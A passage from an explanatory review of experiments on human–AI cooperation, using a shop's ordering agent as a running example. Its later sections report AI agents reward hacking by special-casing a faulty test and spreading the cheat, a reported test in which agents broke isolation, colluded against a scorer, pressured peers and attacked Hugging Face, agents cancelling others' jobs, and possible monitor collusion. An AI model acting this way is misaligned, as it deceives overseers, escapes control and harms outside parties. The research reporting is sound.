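These results seem to conflict with those of Dvorak and colleagues, whose players did not cooperate less when a partner might secretly have delegated. The rules may explain the difference. In the earlier study, everyone could delegate when it was their turn to have AI support, whereas the participants in Bonn could not use a tool that others might have had, and may have resented it. The Bonn study is also far smaller.

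Other evidence is also mixed. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, an experiment by Shen and colleagues found that giving one player an AI assistant did not significantly change overall cooperation, although players without one saw their assisted partners as more competitive and less warm. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that when people see only anonymous group totals, the group's behaviour predicts cooperation, regardless of how their partners are labelled.

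### A partner that sometimes breaks its word

Some language models can remove the penalty even when people know their partner is an AI. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,152 students at five Chinese universities, run between March and May 2024. Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner. Before choosing, both players sent two short messages. The partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents, and half of the participants knew which.

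The agents differed only in a short description of their character. The cooperative agent was described as caring about its partner's payoff as well as its own, and the selfish agent as caring only about its own. The fair agent was described as valuing fairness and its partner's interests, but putting its own interests somewhat higher.

Among participants who knew what their partner was, cooperation with the selfish agent was 0.97 standard deviations lower than cooperation between humans. With the cooperative agent it was 0.52 standard deviations lower, even though that agent kept all its promises. With the fair agent it was only 0.11 standard deviations lower. That difference was not statistically significant, but with 144 people in each group, the data are also compatible with a true reduction of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

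The fair agent sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. Experts who read its reasoning judged that it did so mainly to avoid risk or unequal payoffs. Wang and colleagues argue that this behaviour resembles strong reciprocity, a human tendency to cooperate but to stop cooperating with those who don't return it. They argue that people recognise that the usual norms apply to such a partner, whereas unconditional cooperation invites exploitation.

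Material incentives can't explain the result. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Defecting therefore earned a participant 10 more points than cooperating if the partner cooperated, and 30 more if the partner defected. Cooperating earns fewer points with a partner that sometimes defects than with one that never does. Each partner was also new, so participants had no reason to cooperate for the sake of later rounds with the same partner.

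Participants' expectations are a better explanation. After the game, they guessed how often other people in their condition had cooperated, and earned a bonus if they were right. Those who had played the fair agent guessed higher than those who had played humans, by 0.65 standard deviations, but did not cooperate more. When Wang and colleagues compared people with similar estimates, those who had played humans cooperated either more than those who had played the fair agent or about as much. The fair agent may therefore have raised the amount of cooperation people thought was normal, offsetting their reluctance to cooperate with a machine without removing it.

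The experiment doesn't show that breaking promises helps, because the fair and cooperative agents also had different instructions and wrote different messages, and the fair agent reached more agreements to cooperate. A clearer test would keep the messages the same and change only how often the agent broke its word. Participants also saw the result of every round, so by the tenth round they knew a good deal about how such agents behave. The study is therefore weaker evidence about a wholesaler's first dealing with an agent.

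The selfish and cooperative agents did better when participants knew only that their partner might be a human or a machine than when they knew it was an AI. The gap from the human level was 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.97 for the selfish agent, and 0.19 instead of 0.52 for the cooperative one. The fair agent did about as well as humans in both conditions. A shop that wants to be open about its agent might therefore lose less if the agent objects to short deliveries than if it politely accepts them.

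### Doubt, guilt and money

The Stag Hunt used by Dvorak and colleagues helps to show why people cooperate less with an AI. If the partner cooperates, a player earns 8 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. Nobody can profit by exploiting a cooperative partner, so a player who wants money should defect only if they think the partner is more likely to defect than to cooperate. Cooperation still fell from 76% to 70% when ChatGPT decided, which suggests that some people doubted it would cooperate. Participants also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4).

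In 2021, Karpus and colleagues found no significant drop in cooperation with the AI in their Stag Hunt, where people cooperated 86% of the time with humans and 80% with the AI. But the difference is about as large as the one Dvorak and colleagues found, and it could easily go undetected with only about 100 people in each group. Participants in the 2021 study predicted cooperation equally often from both kinds of partner, but were less confident when they predicted it from the AI. Karpus and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the role of doubt about whether the AI would cooperate.

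Some people, however, do expect language models to cooperate. *Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a laboratory experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes on a guessing game. In a typical version, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects everyone else to choose 50 should choose about 33, a player who expects everyone else to choose 33 should choose about 22, and so on down to zero. People chose lower numbers against LLMs than against humans, and many more of them chose zero. Those who chose zero cited the models' reasoning ability and, to the researchers' surprise, their tendency to cooperate. The game is not a social dilemma, so it shows what people expect of a model but not whether they would return its cooperation.

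Guilt better explains the behaviour of second players in the trust game, who knew that the AI had already cooperated. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American participants. Among second players in Japan, 66% shared with a human and 56% with an AI, which was not a statistically significant difference. Among the Americans, 75% shared with a human and 34% with an AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated at almost the same rate with humans (41%) and AI (42%).

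Among participants who had exploited an AI, the Japanese also reported more guilt than the Americans, with averages of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. This fits the guilt explanation, but only people who had exploited their partner rated their guilt about doing so, and those who would have felt guiltiest had probably chosen to share. The difference between the two groups also means that a penalty measured in one country may not apply to a wholesaler in another.

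A broader review, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), combined 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024 that compared human partners with equally capable artificial ones. People were less generous towards the artificial partners and less concerned about treating them morally, but took risks on them and relied on them about as much as they did with humans. Most of these studies provide little evidence about current language models, but the results also make it unlikely that distrust alone explains the penalty.

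People may penalize an AI more because it has no use for money, but they still penalize it when a person or institution stands to lose. In later experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game. Dvorak and colleagues found a penalty even when a particular participant stood to lose, though it was smaller. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 7 percentage points in their study and by 13 in the American one, and second players in their trust game returned only 8% less. The studies used different payoffs and participants, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would keep the game and the AI's behavior the same and vary only who receives its earnings.

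Showing the wholesaler the agent's good payment record won't stop short deliveries if the wholesaler already expects the agent to pay and feels free to shortchange it. The record would be more useful if the main problem were doubt about the agent. The shop could instead make clear that its owner bears the loss and will respond to it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes work by Makovi and colleagues, who found that rewards and punishments can reduce people's bias against partners they believe to be machines. For example, the agent could count the cans and deduct the price of any missing ones from Friday's payment.

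## Experiments with people: what repeated play and conversation change

In most of the experiments described so far, people met each partner only once, but the wholesaler deals with the same agent every Monday, can write to it, and can learn from how it behaves. Both conversation and experience affect how people treat an AI, though experience can make their trust less accurate.

### Playing GPT-5.2 with and without a chat

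Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas each, with the payoffs from the first section and an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the October 2026 version of their paper, each person took part in one of four treatments:

- playing GPT-5.2 with no messages;
- playing GPT-5.2 with one chat before the first round of each game;
- playing GPT-5.2 with a chat before every round;
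- playing another participant with a chat before every round.

Participants who played with the AI knew it was an AI. The paper does not print the model's instructions and reports only that they left out how many games there were and which one was in progress, so it is unclear whether the model cooperated by default or because its instructions encouraged it to.

The table shows how often participants cooperated. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's regression results.

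| Partner and chat | All rounds | First round of each game | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 58% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat per game | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Another person, chat every round | 76% | 83% | 80% |

A single chat raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one point. In the earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, chatting every round raised cooperation between humans by another 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to repair cooperation after a defection. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games in ten and rarely defected first, so there was little to repair.

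When people could chat every round, they cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person, a borderline significant difference (*p* = 0.051). In the last three games the gap was 3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

This is good evidence that people who can talk to an AI don't necessarily cooperate with it less than with a person. It doesn't show that talking removes the machine penalty, because no human pairs in the experiment played without chat. Human pairs in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment did play without chat, and they cooperated only 26% of the time, but they saw each other's moves through a signal that was wrong one time in ten. Such errors make cooperation riskier, so the 26% isn't comparable with the 49% for GPT-5.2.

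### Which people to compare with

An earlier version of the paper reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It had no human pairs of its own, so it used Dvorak and Fehrler's data. In the last three games, those pairs cooperated about 99% of the time when they could chat every round, compared with about 82% for people playing the AI. Anwar and Georgalos concluded at the time that people approach an AI defensively and that experience with a cooperative AI doesn't build trust the way experience with a cooperative person does.

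The new human pairs reached only 80% in the same games, although they had the same payoffs and chance of another round as Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs, and clearer information about each other's moves. The two groups of human pairs differ by about 19 points, more than twice the gap between human and AI partners in the new experiment. The comparison between human and AI partners within the new experiment is better, because the same researchers ran all four treatments with the same software. But the result needs repeating elsewhere, because its direction depends on which human pairs are used.

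### Estimating people's strategies

A strategy specifies a move for every possible history, whereas an experiment shows only the moves people made in the histories that arose. Anwar and Georgalos therefore estimate strategies statistically. They start from a list of six:

- always cooperate;
- always defect;
- tit-for-tat;
- grim trigger;
- a trigger strategy that punishes for two rounds;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

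They assume that each person follows one of these strategies but sometimes makes a mistake. They then find the mix of strategies and the rate of mistakes that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose people make a mistake in 10% of rounds. A partner plays C, D, C, C, C, and the person plays C, C, D, C, C. Tit-for-tat prescribes these moves, so their probability under tit-for-tat is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Someone who always cooperates would have to make one mistake, in round 3, which gives 0.066. Someone playing grim trigger would have to make two, which gives 0.007. The choices are 9 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under constant cooperation, and 81 times as likely as under grim trigger. But if both players cooperate in all five rounds, the probability is 0.59 under all three strategies.

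Without chat, the method classifies 40% of people as always defecting, and the other main strategy is grim trigger. With one chat per game, it classifies almost no one as always defecting and 56% as playing grim trigger.

When people chat with their partner every round, their strategies depend on whether the partner is a person or GPT-5.2. Tit-for-tat is the most common strategy against a person, used by 40% of people, but nobody uses it against GPT-5.2 (*p* = 0.001). The share of people who always cooperate is 15% against a person and 40% against GPT-5.2, though this difference is not quite significant (*p* = 0.062).

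These estimates are uncertain, partly because people cooperated so much that few rounds could separate the strategies. The earlier version of the paper reports the same estimates for this treatment over all seven games, but its estimates for the last three games have only 12% of people always cooperating and 21–22% using each of four other strategies. People may have become more conditional as they gained experience, but such an even split could also mean that the data can't tell these strategies apart.

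### Why one chat was enough

People who always defected against GPT-5.2 lost many points by doing so. The model played much like tit-for-tat, against which constant defection earns 105 points per game on average and constant cooperation earns 150. Defecting made sense only for someone who thought the chance that GPT-5.2 would cooperate conditionally was below about 27%, the threshold from the theory section, and anyone who thought so was badly wrong.

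A chat could correct this belief because the model described its strategy. In the chats before play, GPT-5.2 promised to cooperate 97.5% of the time and threatened to punish defection 95.5% of the time. People said much less about their strategies. When two people chatted before every round, they promised to cooperate in 45% of their turns, but never made a threat or said that their cooperation depended on their partner's.

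The AI and human partners also wrote different things and played differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the partner's identity. People might have cooperated just as much with a human who explained a simple rule and kept to it. This hardly matters for the shop, because its agent can explain its rule either way. It could tell the wholesaler at the start that it pays in full every Friday, deducts the price of missing cans, and returns to normal after the next complete delivery.

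Other studies that Anwar and Georgalos review mostly found that messages increase cooperation. Crandall and colleagues found in 2018 that even pre-written messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines, bringing it to the level of human pairs. Niszczota and colleagues found that communication also raises cooperation with language models in one-shot games. But Bogliacino and colleagues found that AI-generated promises were more frequent than human ones and each was believed less, so overall trust was about the same.

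### Who broke cooperation, and what followed

When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down, the person had almost always defected first. The model then punished for longer than people did. Its estimated strategy was mostly tit-for-tat without chat (90%) and with a chat every round (64%), but with a single chat it was split between tit-for-tat (47%) and grim trigger (43%). Anwar and Georgalos attribute these differences to the situations the model faced in each treatment rather than to a change in the model.

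They also report that players almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats only about half the time. The result about threats mainly describes GPT-5.2, because the figures combine both sides of the conversation and the model made nearly all the threats. In the treatment with a chat every round, it made about 544 of 558. In 108 cases, a player made a threat after the partner had defected in the previous round, and in half of these the player then defected. People made at most about 14 of those 108 threats.

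Some of these threats may not have been empty. If the model writes "choose B again and I will stop cooperating" and then cooperates, it has let one defection pass, but its choice is consistent with the threat. The measure still counts the threat as not carried out. A wholesaler who had sent one short delivery would want to know whether the agent was threatening to respond to that delivery or only to another one.

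The evidence that people keep promises to a machine is weaker than it appears from the overall figures. In the every-round treatment, people told the AI a definite rule for their own play only 26 times, and followed it in 22 of those cases.

### Warranted trust or missing vigilance?

If 40% of people really do cooperate with GPT-5.2 whatever it does, they chose a good strategy for this particular partner, and in that sense their reliance matched its trustworthiness. The model rarely defected first, and no strategy earns more against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation when δ = 0.8.

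Vigilance, however, is a readiness to respond if the partner changes, and people have little chance to show it when their partner almost never defects first. Whether they are vigilant would matter if the model did change. Once a partner begins to defect for good, a person who always cooperates earns nothing for the rest of the game. A tit-for-tat player earns nothing in the first of those rounds and then 17 points in each later one, for an average total of 68. Being ready to retaliate does not lower a player's earnings if the partner keeps cooperating.

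The method may also classify a more sensible strategy as "unconditional cooperation". Since the model rarely defected first, most of its defections must have been responses to a person's own. Suppose a person defects in round 2 and the model retaliates in round 3. In round 4, a tit-for-tat player would defect in response, while someone who accepts the punishment would cooperate and end the cycle of retaliation. The method counts this cooperation as evidence of unconditional cooperation, but the person may have recognised that the model was responding to their own defection, and might have reacted quite differently if it had defected first.

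People also questioned the AI while cooperating with it. When they could chat every round, they asked about their partner's strategy in 30% of their turns with the AI, compared with 17% with a person, and brought up its credibility in 12%, compared with 2%. But a partner isn't bound by its answers to such questions. GPT-5.2 mostly answered truthfully here, whereas in the Diner's Dilemma that Shi and colleagues studied, it acted against almost 97% of its announcements.

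An experimenter could settle the question by having an AI partner and a human partner each defect at the same fixed point, without provocation, and comparing how people respond. The experimenter could also charge people a small fee to see their partner's last move. Anwar and Georgalos showed every move for free, so their participants never had to decide whether to check. The wholesaler has to decide this whenever an agent claims that ten cans were missing.

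Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had adults play repeated trust games with an AI and with people. Participants initially trusted the AI and people about equally. As the games went on, they invested more with the AI than with people and were more willing to invest with it again after a loss.

Tan and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person's expectation moves towards each new result by a fraction of the gap, called the learning rate. Suppose someone expects to get $15 back and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.4 they will expect $9 next time, and with a rate of 0.1, $13.50. The estimated learning rate for bad results was lower when the partner was an AI.

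Tan and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but a lack of vigilance would produce the same pattern. A low learning rate helps when a steady partner occasionally fails by accident, because overreacting would end a good relationship, but it is harmful when a failure is the first sign of a change, such as a new model snapshot that handles invoices differently. The result also concerns AI partners in general, so it may not hold for a particular language model.

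### Choosing between people and bots

A wholesaler with limited stock can also choose whom to supply. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied such choices in three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points can keep them or invest them in one of two candidates, who then receives 30. Both candidates decide in advance how many of the 30 they would return. Before choosing, the selector can ask both the same question and read their answers.

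In the mixed groups, five people were selectors, and the ten candidates were five people and five GPT-4o bots. The researchers gave the bots the rules but no advice on strategy. Pairings changed every round and players were anonymous, so selectors could learn how candidates behaved in general but could not build a relationship with any one of them.

The bots were much better partners than the people. In the first experiment, they returned 19.1 points on average, while the people in the same groups returned 11.4. The bots' returns also varied less and matched their promises more closely.

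Selectors in that experiment did not know which candidates were bots, and they failed to benefit from them. They chose a person in 45% of rounds and a bot in 41%, and otherwise kept their points. They expected 13.7 points from bots, far less than bots actually gave, and 12.8 from people, somewhat more than people gave. Yet the bots were easy to recognise because their answers averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people. A selector who always chose the longer answer would have found the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds. Real selectors did so in 63%, even in the second half of the game.

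Experience made some of the selectors' expectations less accurate. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, the same team's conference paper on the first two experiments, compares the first and last rounds. In the first round, selectors expected 11.8 points from human candidates, who returned 12.9. By the last round, they expected 13.7 and the human candidates returned 9.7. Selectors had attributed the bots' generous returns to people and people's low returns to the bots.

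In the second experiment, the researchers showed some selectors an icon that marked each candidate as a person or a bot. At first these selectors avoided the bots, but over ten rounds they learned what each type returned and began choosing bots more often than people. They still underestimated the bots, but by less than when identities were hidden. A third experiment with twice as many rounds broadly confirmed these results.

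Disclosing the agent therefore hurts the shop at first and helps it later. Dvorak and colleagues' results suggested that a shop could get better treatment by hiding its agent. But a hidden agent that pays reliably improves the reputation of all buyers, including those who pay late, while a disclosed one can earn a reputation for itself. To benefit, the shop has to get through the first few weeks of suspicion, and its agent has to be more reliable than the human buyers it competes with.

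Jiang and colleagues found very little evidence that human candidates returned more, or changed how they wrote, in response to competition from the bots.

### What the label "AI" can teach

The icons helped selectors because all the bots behaved alike. They ran on one model, and the researchers had prevented them from learning during the game. A bot that could learn might have responded to selectors' growing trust in bots by returning less. Jiang and colleagues found that five other leading models behaved much like GPT-4o under the same instructions. But instructions to make a profit could change that. In Affonso's comparison, models' cooperation rates in other games ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

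If a wholesaler deals with both generous and selfish agents that are all labelled "AI", the confusion seen in the first experiment is likely to recur, this time between models, and the wholesaler would give the selfish agents too much credit and the generous ones too little. A label with the model's name and version would help more than "AI" alone, and so would a record of the particular shop.

In an earlier study described in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, people did not overcome their distrust of bots with experience. The bots were not language models, and people cooperated more when they did not know they were playing with bots. The results with GPT-4o may differ because it returned about seven points more than people did, enough to notice within a few rounds. People may need much longer to learn that an AI is only slightly more reliable than a person.

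Few other experiments have had people play a language model repeatedly in a social dilemma. Anwar and Georgalos cite one by Orland, Takemoto and Külpmann (2026) and one by Jiang, Wang and Hui, *When Trust Collides* (2025). In the latter, participants played three sessions, always against a language model, but were told that the opponent was a person, a rule-based AI or a language model. Any difference between sessions should therefore come from what people believed about the partner.

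Anwar and Georgalos describe the play in that study as broadly cooperative. But with only 30 participants, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a penalty as small as most of those Dvorak and colleagues found.

A half-hour laboratory session is also a poor substitute for months of interaction. A longer study of trust could give participants something to lose each week and make the agent less reliable partway through, to measure how soon they start checking its work.

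## Teams and populations: how other agents change a model's conduct

Suppose the shop's agent joins an ordering platform that fifty other shops' agents also use, and each agent can read how the others settled their disputes. The wholesaler knows from months of Friday invoices that the shop's agent pays the correct ones. The shop's agent now sees that another agent disputed a correct invoice and that the platform's software approved the refund. Its good record may be of little use in predicting what it does next, because it built that record before it had seen such examples.

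### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a similar situation with programming tasks. Each task came with tests for the code, but one test had a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code written specially for the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer. This cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score.

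When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each team shared a file of the code that every teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if not. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison can't establish the cause, because a team with an early cheater may have had a task that was easier to cheat on. In later experiments, Vaid therefore planted the file's contents, using code from a real cheater, and changed one feature at a time. The share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the file to 96% with one. For GPT-4.1 the share went up from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra showed a smaller increase, from 17% to 58%.

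Being in a team was not enough to cause cheating. In the first round of the team experiment, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who had an empty file and did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

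Even the 7% cheating rate matters more in a team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. One accepted cheat is enough to influence the rest, which someone who had tested only single agents would not expect.

### What rejecting the cheat achieved

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat under different labels. Nearly all copied it when it was labelled "accepted", and most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code instead of relying on the tests. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file went on to cheat.

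Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changes behaviour so much. It also shows working code to an agent whose honest attempts keep failing. Rejecting the cheat withdraws the permission but leaves the method visible. For example, if the platform rejects a false dispute but still displays its wording, other agents can copy it. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the file stops the copying.

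Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated when the file marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this effect. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so here too a model's developer is a poor predictor of its conduct.

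### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating spreads. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

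Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap probably overstates the effect of copying. Agents were placed next to the planted cheater at random, but whether their other neighbours later cheated was not random. A task that makes cheating easy will lead more agents to cheat, and so give more agents cheating neighbours, even if none of them copy each other. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, with no cheat to copy.

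The influence also seems to fade when an agent starts afresh. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new task in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. Restarting the shop's agent might therefore undo much of the damage, as long as it does not reread the same log. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem.

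### When nobody is responsible

A model can also behave worse in a team without copying anyone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. In the test data, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27 people. That costs at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient, so the builder has to give up one of the two goals.

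In one version, a single agent built the whole program. In the other, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. On a second task, building a news recommender that balanced page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone, or even in a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave.

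Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after a regression controlled for these three behaviours. The link was much weaker for the news task. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements.

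Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. The researchers tried having agents review each other's work, having them look for safety problems in particular, giving them a group chat, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Two measures worked best in combination:

- the manager appointed one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file;
- before dividing the work, the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe.

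The lead made the team more likely to test the program and repair it. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts, but did not affect testing. Together, the lead and the document brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent, and nearly did so for the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

The shop could have this problem if one agent counted deliveries, a second paid invoices and a third wrote to suppliers. Each could do its own job properly while the shop kept paying for cans it never received or left a correct invoice unpaid. On this evidence, giving one agent the authority to stop or release payments would be better than telling all three to watch for errors.

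### One agent for each user

In those teams, every agent had the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a resource. It compared two setups. In one, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. In the other, a single coordinator served everyone. The table shows average results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

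| Shared resource | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, groups of users placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

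The teams failed for different reasons. In the computing budget task, many agents in large teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the joint order task, the special request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but it was in that agent's context by the time it paid in only 47–67% of cases. When the request was missing, the result would look like a broken agreement to the person who had asked for a side dish, although the agent had not yet seen the message.

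The remedies also differed. Appointing a lead helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the joint order did no better than rerunning the failed cases. Rerunning fixed 46% of Opus 5's failures, while blocking payment until the agent had read all its messages fixed 73%. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95%, above the coordinator's.

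A group of agents can get a good result even when its members treat each other badly. Between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without agreement, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A user whose job was cancelled would still have good reason not to trust the other agents. A coordinator also cannot replace separate agents everywhere, because a shop and a wholesaler who disagree about an invoice will each want their own agent.

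Agents may also interfere with each other because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents completed more jobs when each agent received a different number. For the model Sol, the average rose from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs out of eight. It fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Fifty copies of one ordering agent might likewise all order from the same wholesaler on the same morning and cause a shortage without meaning to.

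### Agents that gave up their own success

Some agents have shown the opposite of free-riding. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test on tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines these agents' messages and private reasoning.

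Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they worked together on ways to trick the automatic scorer. Some ran what METR calls "self-risking experiments", which could make an agent fail its own task but would give the others useful information. Agents recruited volunteers for these, especially from among those with little budget left, and pressured reluctant ones. One agent with a very large budget left worried that it would forfeit its own chance of success. After others urged it on, it decided that its utility was "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational. METR noticed no agents that benefited from the others' work without contributing.

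These agents behaved unlike the reasoning models that kept their points in the public goods games, but they may have given up less than it seems. Many wrongly believed that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an illegitimate answer and so had little left to lose. Another agent removed its experiment shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high for the likely benefit. METR's analysis software classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak as looking for information about the scorer, and only 21 as showing an interest in helping peers or the group.

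The origin of the behaviour is uncertain. A researcher noted that training had taught these agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this. The sociologist Or Rubin, quoted in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), suggests that models trained to be agreeable give in to pressure, or that they imitate the self-sacrifice in human writing. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) adds that the agents may have treated the whole group as themselves, in which case they were not helping others. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR used AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and these readers made mistakes.

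### Whom such loyalty serves

These agents cooperated in the game-theory sense, because they accepted an individual loss, or at least the risk of one, for a joint benefit. But that benefit was help with their shared effort to cheat. OpenAI wanted to know whether each agent could complete its task by the permitted method, and the agents' sacrifices helped hide the answer. The agents also attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. METR found that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task but very rarely held back for that reason.

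When an agent is generous in a trade, it may be giving away its own user's money. Suppose the wholesaler's agent writes that it will miss its monthly target unless the shop's agent accepts 90 cans and pays for 100. If the shop's agent agrees, the shop loses the price of ten cans to help the other agent. Agents that cooperate can also harm people outside the deal, as sellers do when they fix prices.

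Cassel and colleagues tested a similar conflict. An agent had just enough space in a shared computing queue to finish its jobs before a deadline, and a second agent could make no progress unless the first gave up some of that space. Of the five models tested, Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up space. Across seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards models of their own family, while Grok was less considerate towards its own. The study measured behaviour, not motives, and the results varied greatly between settings. Still, a shop whose agent runs on the same model as its wholesaler's agent has reason to check whether its agent's concessions favour the shop or the wholesaler.

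Favouritism would be more serious in an agent whose job is to check another. Cassel and colleagues point out that developers often use one model to monitor another, which fails if the monitor sides with the model it is watching. They also note that nobody has yet shown a link between consideration for other models and such collusion. Agents can also show too little concern, as members of the sepsis teams did when they ignored problems outside their assigned parts. The shop needs an agent that will help other agents when this serves the shop and report them when they cheat.

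### Similar averages, different individuals

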